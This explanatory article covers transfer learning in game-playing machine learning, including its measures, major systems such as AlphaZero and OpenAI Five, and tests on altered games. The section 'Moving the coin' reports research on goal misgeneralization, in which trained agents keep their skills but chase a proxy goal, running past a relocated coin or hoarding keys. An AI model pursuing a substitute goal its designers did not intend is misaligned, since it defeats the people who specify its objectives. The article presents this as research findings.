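# Transfer learning between games and tasks in machine learning

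## What transfer learning means and how it is measured

Transfer learning means using what a system learned on one task to learn or perform another task better. The system trains first on the source task, and researchers then train or test it on the target task. For instance, learning to recognise cars in photographs may make it quicker to learn to recognise trucks. Games are well suited to studying transfer because many of them have similar screens, controls and aims, and scores make progress easy to measure. For most of the field's history, a system trained on one game usually had to train again for the next, even if a person would have found the two games similar. Since 2026, broadly trained language models have been able to solve some kinds of unfamiliar game without retraining. People use the word "transfer" for both kinds of system, but the two differ considerably in what carries over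 and how it can be detected.

### Networks, training and policies

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel on a screen, and outputs another list, such as a rating for each button a player could press. It computes the output by multiplying and adding numbers in successive layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, which hold what the network has learned. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from what its designers want (the "loss"), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this, often millions of times. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses nothing learned earlier.

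For a job like telling cats from dogs, the designers can supply the right answer for each picture. Games seldom come with a right answer for each moment of play, so game-playing networks mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the parts with a racing game. The program, or agent, observes a state (the pixels of the track, perhaps also its speed and the time elapsed) and picks an action, such as steering or braking. It receives a reward of one when it crosses the finishing line and zero until then. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, and in current systems that rule is usually a neural network. Training looks for weights that make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

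r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below one. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, so the agent does better by reaching them sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.37 when discounted over 100 steps and about 0.13 over 200.

If it now rains on the track, the buttons and the reward stay the same, and only the car's response changes. A standard agent often has to retrain from scratch in such a case, as Hoppmann and Scholz point out, although much of what it learned about driving still applies. Transfer learning is the attempt to reuse that knowledge instead of relearning it.

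### The formal definition

*A Survey on Transfer Learning*, by Pan and Yang, gives a widely used definition. A domain, D = {X, P(X)}, is a set of possible inputs and a probability distribution that describes how often different inputs occur. A task, T = {Y, f}, is a set of possible outputs and a function f from inputs to outputs, which the system has to learn from examples. Transfer learning aims to improve the learning of the target task's function by using knowledge from a source domain and task, where the source and target differ in domain, task, or both.

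Their running example is a program that sorts documents. The program might be applied to documents in another language, which changes the set of inputs, or to documents on other topics, which changes only the distribution of inputs. It might have to sort documents into ten categories instead of two, which changes the outputs. Or the balance between the same categories might shift, which changes the function.

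The definition covers failed attempts at transfer as well as successful ones. When earlier training makes a system learn the target task more slowly or end up worse at it, researchers call this negative transfer, and Pan and Yang list avoiding it as an open problem. The definition also sets no minimum on how much the source and target must differ. Adding rain to a race track is enough of a difference, and so is moving from racing to chess, so saying that a system "shows transfer" is not very informative without naming the source and target.

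Pan and Yang do not cover reinforcement learning, and their terms fit games a little awkwardly. In document classification, the inputs do not depend on the classifier, but the screens a game-playing agent sees depend on how it plays. An agent that never clears the first level never sees the second. For two games, the practical question is how much their screens, actions, rewards and dynamics overlap. Pan and Yang call two domains related when an explicit or implicit relationship connects their inputs. This definition is vague, but an obvious place to look for such a relationship between commercial games is their shared design structure, meaning the controls, goals, physics and visual conventions they have in common because people designed them for other people.

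Experiments on transfer are older than this vocabulary. Psychologists were studying transfer in people by 1901, and Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi appear to have published the first paper on transfer in neural networks, in 1976. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, describes the early experiments, in which a simple network learned to tell apart letters drawn on a grid of 7 by 5 dots. An untrained network needed 12 presentations to learn E, F and T, but only three if it had first learned A, B and T. The experiments also showed negative transfer, as learning A and B took two presentations for an untrained network and eight for one trained on E and F. Pratt et al. (1991), in *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, moved weights from small speech-recognition networks into larger ones, which made learning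 up to ten times faster. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained one network on several tasks at once, with a layer of weights shared between them. In a simulated driving problem, a network that also learned features such as the position of the road's edges made 15.9% less steering error than the best network trained on steering alone. By 2009 there was enough work on transfer in reinforcement learning for Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, to survey it and set out measures that researchers continued to use.

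### Reusing an algorithm, reusing weights, adapting in context

DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The results show that the algorithm works across several games, but this is not transfer under Pan and Yang's definition, because the Go network uses nothing learned from chess. Reports of "one system that masters many games" often refer to this kind of repeated training, and readers who miss this will think the trained player is more general than it is.

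Transfer learning ordinarily means reusing trained weights. Pretraining is a first, broad stage of training that produces weights for many later tasks, and fine-tuning is further training of that network on a new task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a classroom demonstration with 600 images in the source task and only 30 in the target task. One network was trained from scratch on the 30 images. A second kept the pretrained weights frozen and trained only a new final layer. A third was fine-tuned, with the pretrained weights changing about 30 times more slowly than the final layer, because larger updates on so few examples would have erased what the network had already learned. Fine-tuning reached 76.7% accuracy averaged over eight runs, and both forms of reuse clearly beat training from scratch, even though the target task included cats and trucks and the source task did not.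 According to the book, the detection of edges, colour blobs and textures carried over. In language processing, reusing pretrained weights is so common that, according to *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), transfer learning effectively means starting from a pretrained language model.

With in-context adaptation, the system adjusts to a new task without any change to its weights, using the instructions, a few solved examples or the results of its own earlier moves. This ability comes from pretraining, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that the new tasks must not be "totally unrelated" to those in pretraining. Material that looks relevant does not always help. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) tested whether showing a model one solved game puzzle before a question about a real-world image would improve its answer.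 Average accuracy fell by 1.34 points, with clear differences between models and between kinds of reasoning. The puzzles were paired with questions at random from a pool of 168, so the result does not show how a well-chosen example would affect accuracy.

In-context adaptation also makes it harder to tell which part of a system is responsible for its performance. A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. If the model plays better on its hundredth move than on its first, the improvement is stored in the accumulated text and notes and disappears if someone erases them, whereas a fine-tuned network keeps its gains. The harness may also account for part of a good score, a complication that older single-game systems mostly did not raise.

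### Measures of transfer

To measure transfer in a system that trains on the target task, researchers plot two learning curves of score against amount of training. One is for a learner that starts with something from the source task, and the other is for a learner that starts from scratch. Taylor and Stone describe five ways of comparing them. "Jumpstart" is the difference in score before any training on the target task. Time to threshold is how long each learner takes to reach a set score. Asymptotic performance is the final score, once learning has levelled off. Total reward is all the reward a learner collects during training, measured as the area under its curve, and the transfer ratio compares the two areas.

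These measures can give conflicting results, as in this invented example. A network trained from scratch needs 10 million frames (screen images) of play to reach 80 points and ends at 100. With transfer, it needs 6 million frames to reach 80 but ends at 90. The areas under the learning curves can also be calculated if both scores are assumed to start at zero, rise in a straight line at the rate these figures imply, and stay flat once they reach their final values.

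| Measure (invented figures) | From scratch | With transfer | Transfer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before any training on the target | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| Frames needed to reach 80 points | 10 million | 6 million | positive |
| Final score | 100 | 90 | negative |
| Area under the curve at 10 million frames | 400 | 596 | positive (ratio 1.49) |
| Area under the curve at 40 million frames | 3,375 | 3,296 | negative (ratio 0.98) |

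So transfer is positive on speed and negative on final score, and whether it "worked" depends on the goal. A team with a small budget would use the transferred network, but a team that wants the strongest possible player would train from scratch, which takes longer.

The example also shows weaknesses that Taylor and Stone find in each measure. The threshold is arbitrary, and the transferred network would never reach one set at 95. Final scores can take impractically long to settle. The head start does not measure learning at all. Total reward and the transfer ratio depend on when the experimenter stops counting. The ratio also changes if both learners get a bonus point at the end of every game, although neither plays any differently. Its formula varies too. Taylor and Stone subtract the from-scratch area before dividing, so zero means no effect, while others divide one area by the other,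 as in the table, so one means no effect. Taylor and Stone advise reporting several measures together, and there seems to be no better option.

Measures of transfer can disagree in real experiments. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared four transfer set-ups with a baseline that took 435 epochs, or rounds of training, to reach a score of 400. None of the four started with a higher score than the baseline. Two reached the threshold sooner, after 357 and 319 epochs, and two much later, after 746 and 872. The quickest set-up had a lower transfer ratio than the second quickest, 1.363 against 1.562, so the choice of the best set-up depends on the measure. Transfer can also speed up learning without improving the final score. *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* (Pratt, 1992) found that networks which began from an exact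 copy of the source weights finished worse than networks which began from random ones, because large weights that were no use on the new problem were slow to change. When Pratt shrank the unhelpful weights and kept the helpful ones large, the networks learned faster on six of seven tasks and finished level with those that began from random weights.

Measuring transfer also requires deciding whether to count the source training. If the network in the invented example had trained for 5 million frames on its source game, it would have needed 11 million in all to reach 80 points, more than the 10 million needed from scratch. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, where the evaluation ignores source training, from strong transfer, where it counts. Most of the methods that Taylor and Stone surveyed were evaluated without counting it. That seems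 fair when the source network already exists or will serve many targets, as with a large pretrained model, but much less fair when someone trains on the source game only to learn the target.

This scheme is poorly suited to language models that play with fixed weights, because they have no training curve on the target game, and the natural baseline, the same model without its pretraining, could not read the instructions. Researchers instead test them zero-shot, meaning on a new task without any training on it, preferably using a held-out game, which developers deliberately kept out of training to test transfer. A good score is evidence that the model can handle a new game, but it does not show which earlier task the ability came from or how much training it saved. A poor zero-shot score does not rule out useful transfer either, at least for systems that can be trained further. Before further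 training, Pratt's source networks did much worse on the target tasks than networks trained from random weights, but the same weights, when rescaled, gave training a faster start.

### Near and far transfer

The distance between source and target matters at least as much as the size of the effect. The usual terms for this distance come from research on human learning. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) uses "near transfer" for transfer from one school task to a highly similar one, and "far transfer" for transfer from school subjects to settings outside school. By analogy, going from a dry race track to a wet one is near transfer, and going from games to algebra is far transfer.

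Some language-model studies do report far transfer. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on text versions of games improved by 21.8% on algebra, although they remained poor at the games. The paper attributes the gain to skill at satisfying constraints. That may be right, but training that only taught a model to set out its working more carefully could produce a similar gain. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on competitive games and found that they worked through cases one by one in 72% of their game reasoning and 71% of their mathematical reasoning. Calculating expected values dropped from 78% to 28%, since most mathematics problems don't involve bets. These counts are weaker evidence of transfer than a comparison of scores with and without game training, but they fit the plausible idea that general methods transfer further than rules specific to one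 game. *Stratagem* (2026) contrasts listing every case and computing its payoff, which would suit any decision problem, with the rule "King usually wins, so bet", which is useless outside poker.

Researchers have no agreed line between near and far transfer in machine learning, and psychologists have had the same problem for longer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes a century of stalemate over far transfer in people to studies that differ along several dimensions at once. It proposes nine such dimensions and calls any single estimate of the size of far transfer misguided. Two games can likewise have similar rules but different graphics, or the reverse. For a network that works from pixels, a difference in graphics may be harder to overcome than a difference in rules.

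## How game-playing systems have been trained, one game at a time

The systems that made game-playing AI famous between 2015 and 2019 mostly learned each game separately. DeepMind built the deep Q-network, AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaStar, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five. The developers usually carried a training procedure from one game to the next, although the two systems for modern video games, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, also reused some weights.

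### Atari and board games

The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each action the player could take, the network estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and training moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

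Suppose a shot earns 1 point, the best estimate afterwards is 6, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 6.94, so if the network had estimated 5, the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that estimate. Nothing in this procedure is specific to one game, and DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games. But it trained a new network for each game, on about 38 days' worth of play. When Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write in *From Atari to EVE Online*, a history of Google DeepMind's games research, that DQN "learned to play 49 different games", they mean 49 separate networks.

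AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with a separate network for each game. Each network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, and a search procedure uses both to choose moves. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) kept the network design and nearly all the settings the same for the three games. They changed only the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, scaling it to the typical number of legal moves in each game. To train each network, they used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate self-play games and another 64 to adjust the weights.

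| AlphaZero | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

An input plane is a grid the size of the board that records one kind of fact, such as where a player's knights stand. Because the planes and moves differ between chess and Go, the chess network could not play Go unchanged. Researchers would at least have to replace its first and last layers, then test whether the layers in between were useful. The training times are short only because DeepMind had so much hardware. Thirty-four hours on 5,000 chips is about 170,000 chip-hours, or 19 years on one chip.

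Smaller boards require much less training. *MiniZero* (2023) compared AlphaZero and MuZero on modest hardware, training each model for 9×9 Go or 8×8 Othello on 600,000 games of self-play.

AlphaZero's programmers had to supply the rules of each game, whereas MuZero learns a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part predicts how that list will change after a given action, and what reward will follow. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues applied this design to the three board games and 57 Atari games, training a new network from scratch for each one. Training used 1,016 TPUs for each board game and 40 for each Atari game.

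For each Atari game, MuZero used 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A second version, designed to learn from less play, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score across the games was 2,041% for the first version and 731% for the second. The amount of play needed to learn a new game therefore depends heavily on how strong a player the developers want. The shared settings also suited some games much better than others. In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored zero after 20 billion frames, while human testers averaged 4,753 points.

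### StarCraft II and Dota 2

AlphaStar's developers trained separate agents even within one game. Players of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies, choose one of three races, each with its own mechanics. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained one main agent for each race, plus nine opponents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole group. Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. All three main agents reached Grandmaster level, and AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

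All twelve started reinforcement learning from the weights of a network that the team had trained to predict what human players did in recorded games. That training alone was enough to beat 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, on one map and with one race, reinforcement learning reached a rating of 149 without human data and 1,020 when it started from the imitation weights, on a scale where a program that never acts scores zero. Starting from imitation weights counts as transfer under Pan and Yang's definition, with imitation as the source task and winning as the target task. It is very near transfer, though, since the game and controls stayed the same.

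OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Human players choose from 117 characters, called heroes, but OpenAI Five could handle only 17. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a single training run that lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day.)

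During those months the game's publisher released new versions with altered rules and heroes, and OpenAI kept changing the network's design and inputs. Starting again each time would have taken too long, so the team carried the old weights over by a method they called surgery. They built a new network, perhaps with extra inputs or larger layers, that gave the same action probabilities as the old one for every observation:

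π_new(o) = π_old(o) for all o

If every weight leading from a new input is zero, the input has no effect until further training changes those weights. When OpenAI's researchers could not match the old network's behavior exactly, they settled for an approximate match. They performed more than twenty of these changes, which they called surgeries, and moved to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

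After the match, OpenAI trained a second network from scratch on the final version of the game. This run, called Rerun, took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of the original's computation, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the original. Surgery had clearly saved time, since Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. But the old weights may have limited how good OpenAI Five could become, as happened to Pratt's networks when they started from exact copies. The comparison doesn't show whether they did, because Rerun also benefited from a design and settings that the team had found through ten months of trial and error.

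### Programs that play new games without training

Some programs could already play unfamiliar games in the 1990s. Zillions of Games, a commercial program from 1998, played board games and puzzles that users described in a scripting language. Researchers call this general game playing. Sacré (2025), in *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System*, recounts how it developed through Stanford University's international competition, which began in 2005 and last took place in 2016. The programs received the rules of each game just before play began and had to choose their moves under strict time limits.

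The rules came in a formal language based on logic. In a description of noughts and crosses, for instance, a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn, and three marks in a row win. The language has no built-in boards or even arithmetic, so each description has to define them. That makes descriptions tedious to write, but a program that can read the language needs no other preparation for a new game.

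The winners used this information in different ways. ClunePlayer, which won in 2005, analysed the rules to build its own formula for judging positions. CadiaPlayer won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 by simulating large numbers of games. WoodStock, the 2016 winner, treated choosing a move as a logical constraint problem. Most research has since moved to Ludii, a system whose language builds games from larger, reusable pieces of rules and structure. Its first competition took place in 2022.

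The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) extended the idea to video games. The organisers ran participants' programs on games that the participants had not seen. In its original form, the competition gave each program a simulator, or forward model, in which it could try any sequence of actions and see the results without affecting the real game.

A program that wins an unfamiliar game in this way performs well zero-shot, but usually without transfer. Its skill comes from its search method and the rules or simulator, so it would play just as well if it had never been used on another game.

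### Monte Carlo tree search

CadiaPlayer's method is closely related to the one that AlphaZero and MuZero use. Older chess programs looked ahead through the possible moves and judged the positions they reached with a formula that experts had tuned for chess. Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, dates to 2006, can judge a move by sampling instead. The program builds a tree, in which each branch is a move and each branching point is a position, by repeating four steps:

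1. Selection. The program starts from the current position and follows moves through the part of the tree it has already built. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is how many of those tries ended in a win, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
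3. Playout. From there it plays random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Backup. It updates w and n for every move on the path it took through the tree.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

The formula in the first step balances moves that have done well against moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose c is 1 and, after 100 playouts, move A has won 36 out of 60, B has won 15 out of 30, and C has won 4 out of 10. The formula gives A 0.88, B 0.89 and C 1.08, so the next playout goes to C. C has the worst record so far, but ten tries are too few to rule it out. If C keeps losing, its value drops and the search goes back to A and B.

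AlphaZero and MuZero replace the random playout with their network's estimate of the result and use the network's move probabilities to help choose which moves to search. This makes the search far more selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program it defeated.

The version with random playouts needs no expert knowledge of the game, so it suits games that its programmers have never seen. But it must constantly work out what a move would lead to. Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three uses of the rules inside AlphaZero's search: working out the next position, listing the legal moves, and recognising the end of the game. Random playouts use the rules for the same purposes at every move, and also to determine the final result. Without rules or a simulator, a program could find out what a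 move does only by playing it in the actual game, where it could not take the move back.

The simulator also has to be fast, because an average over a few playouts is unreliable. For a move that wins half the time, the typical error in the estimated win rate is 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and 0.5 points after 10,000. Slowness was one weakness of Stanford's logic-based language, according to Sacré, and commercial video games are far slower. A single game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours on OpenAI's system, and the agent had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from on an average step. Playing thousands of random games to choose one action would have been far too slow, and OpenAI Five's network chose each action directly, without search.

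MuZero does not need a simulator because it searches inside a model it learns from play, but it has to learn a separate model for each game. In Go, searching with the learned model matched searching with AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even when the searches were 100 times longer than those used in training. In Atari games, MuZero's scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate than in Go.

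An agent must get information about how a new game works from a written description, a simulator or its own experience. Broadly trained language models have made the written description easier to supply. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns rules in ordinary language and some recorded play into a working simulator that a search program can use.

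### Why developers started from scratch

Separate training remained common after these five systems. DreamerV3, for example, used one training configuration for more than 150 tasks, but Luo and colleagues note that it learned a separate model and policy for each. Other researchers have trained single networks on many games, so separate training was not technically necessary.

The papers on AlphaZero and MuZero report no attempt to start one game's network with weights from another's. They therefore provide no evidence that developers trained a new network for each game because weights from earlier games were useless.

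The developers had other reasons to start afresh. Silver and colleagues wanted to show that a program could reach superhuman strength with no knowledge beyond the rules, and a Go network that began with chess weights would not have shown this. Berner and colleagues call training from scratch the "safe and common" response when a game or network changes, because choosing which weights to keep is difficult and makes results harder to reproduce. They saw little need for surgery when the final version of a game is available from the start. A company with thousands of TPUs may also have found it easier to train a new network for a day or two than to work out how to transfer anything from an old one.

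The record is much better evidence of how much training each new game required. The strongest programs trained on tens of millions of games to learn a board game, or on weeks to years of play to learn an Atari game. These figures leave out the work of developing the algorithms. AlphaZero took most of its settings from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, and MuZero's developers began with AlphaZero's network design and search settings, so both projects built on what engineers had learned from earlier games.

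AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show that reusing weights from earlier training can save a great deal of training within one game. To find out whether chess weights help with shogi, researchers would have to compare training that starts from those weights with training from scratch.

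## What happens when a familiar game is changed

Researchers can test transfer with a smaller change than going from chess to Go. They train an agent on one game, change that game slightly, and see whether the agent can still play it. They usually test the agent without further training (zero-shot), though some then let it train more. Each agent in these experiments learned a single game, so the results don't show how a broadly trained language model would handle the same changes.

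### Moving the paddle in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the ordinary game and tested it on altered versions. In one they raised the paddle by a few pixels, and in another they put a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. A third had a group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else whenever the ball hit it, and a fourth had no bricks, only three balls to keep in the air.

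They compared A3C with their own system, the schema network, which learns how the game works instead of which button to press. It starts from a list of objects, or parts of objects, each with attributes such as its type and position. From recorded play it learns small cause-and-effect rules, called schemas. One schema might be that if the player presses "left", the paddle will be one position further left at the next step. Every condition in a schema must hold for it to apply, but a single schema is enough to predict a change:

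schema = condition₁ AND condition₂ AND …

prediction = schema₁ OR schema₂ OR … OR no change

A schema is a template that applies anywhere on the screen, so it still holds when the paddle is raised. The learning algorithm adds schemas one at a time. Each new schema must make no false predictions about the recorded play and must account for events that the earlier ones missed. To choose its actions, the system finds the soonest reward its schemas make possible and works backwards to the button presses that would produce it.

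| Average score in Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

In another test, six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one. During training the colours appeared in random positions, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side. The schema network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C with object labels did not favour either side and averaged 1.6.

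The comparison favors A3C in one way, since its scores in the table come from the best two of five training runs, while the schema network's come from all five. But A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari studies use, and readers cannot tell how much skill it lost without its score on the standard game. The schema network also cannot read a screen, so the researchers supplied its objects.

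All these variants kept the physics of the original game. Atari sold Breakout with a variant called Breakthru, in which the ball goes straight through the bricks. A schema that predicts the ball will bounce off bricks would be wrong there, and Kansky and colleagues did not test such a change.

### New levels of the same game

A program can generate thousands of new layouts, which lets researchers measure how many an agent needs to see. The platform game CoinRun generates its levels this way. In each level, a character must get from the left to a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent practised for 256 million steps, so a larger set meant more variety but no more practice.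 Another agent got a new level each time and saw about two million levels.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Deeper network: training levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
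| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to solve 96% of new ones, even though the game's goal and controls never change. A simple maze game required even more training levels. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000 mazes.

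The same team then built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones. The team also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, which is roughly how Atari games present them. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but their scores fell sharply when the order was random. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the levels. An agent that scores well in a game that always starts the same way may therefore have mostly memorized what to do.

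### Moving the coin

In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that runs right earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. To tell these behaviors apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game and then put the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skill but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers intended.

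The researchers also tested what the agents had learned to aim for by making it possible to run through the wall at the end of each level. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values beside the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that it is pursuing some goal, with an average taken over the possible goals. The other is that it is following a policy that isn't aimed at anything. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low and yet

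p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where the two sides are the probabilities of the path under the first and second explanation. The calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues carried it out on a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a path that got stuck, the figure was 7%.

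A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a program that picked at random among rightward moves collected it in 55.5%, presumably because the coin was often in its path.

Agents showed similar behaviour in other games. In one set of mazes, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and agents kept heading for that corner after the cheese had moved. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They had trained with fewer keys than chests, and when keys became plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

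The agent is not always clearly wrong, though. Some agents learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, but nothing in their training had established whether colour or shape mattered.

### Making Atari games easier

An agent's score might drop only because the new version of a game is harder. To address this, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly made the games simpler. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. HackAtari can stop all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, and remove the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo.

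The researchers tested six deep reinforcement learning algorithms on about 30 variants of 17 games. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game. The researchers also recruited people online and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15 more. The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are two of the algorithms.

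| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stays still as the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: player's character turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
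| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, R, from each score, M, and calculate the relative change:

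change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

When the cars in Freeway were stopped, people's performance improved by 99%, while PPO's fell by 77%. Random play scores about 0.5 in this version and 0 in the normal game. Across the 15 games, people improved in 13 and got worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half its score in 10 games.

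In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's position from the opponent's. An agent trained with PPO came to depend on this accidental cue, so it played well in the normal game but worse when the opponent stopped moving.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the contrast with people. The researchers chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them. Some changes in the wider set did not hurt the agents' performance, and PPO scored 413 in Breakout with all the bricks red, slightly more than in the ordinary game. The people were also beginners, averaging 8 points in Breakout against about 30 for professional testers, so they had plenty of room to improve. Some of their gain may have come from practice, since no group played the original game a second time for comparison. They may also have had a hint,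 because the sample instructions for Freeway state that all the cars have stopped.

Some changes also affected how many points were available. Agents in Kangaroo had learned to fight enemies rather than rescue the joey, and the easier version has no enemies. In Asterix, people's scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384 when Obelix replaced the main character, but scores from random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063, so much of the increase probably comes from the game awarding more points.

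None of this explains why PPO's score in Breakout fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. Nothing else in the game changed, and beginners had no trouble with it.

Robustness also depended on the exact change to the game. IMPALA scored 35 and PPO 8 in a version of Freeway with stopped cars, but IMPALA scored 11 and PPO 39 in a version that stops the cars at the edge of the screen. Choosing different variants could easily change how algorithms rank on robustness.

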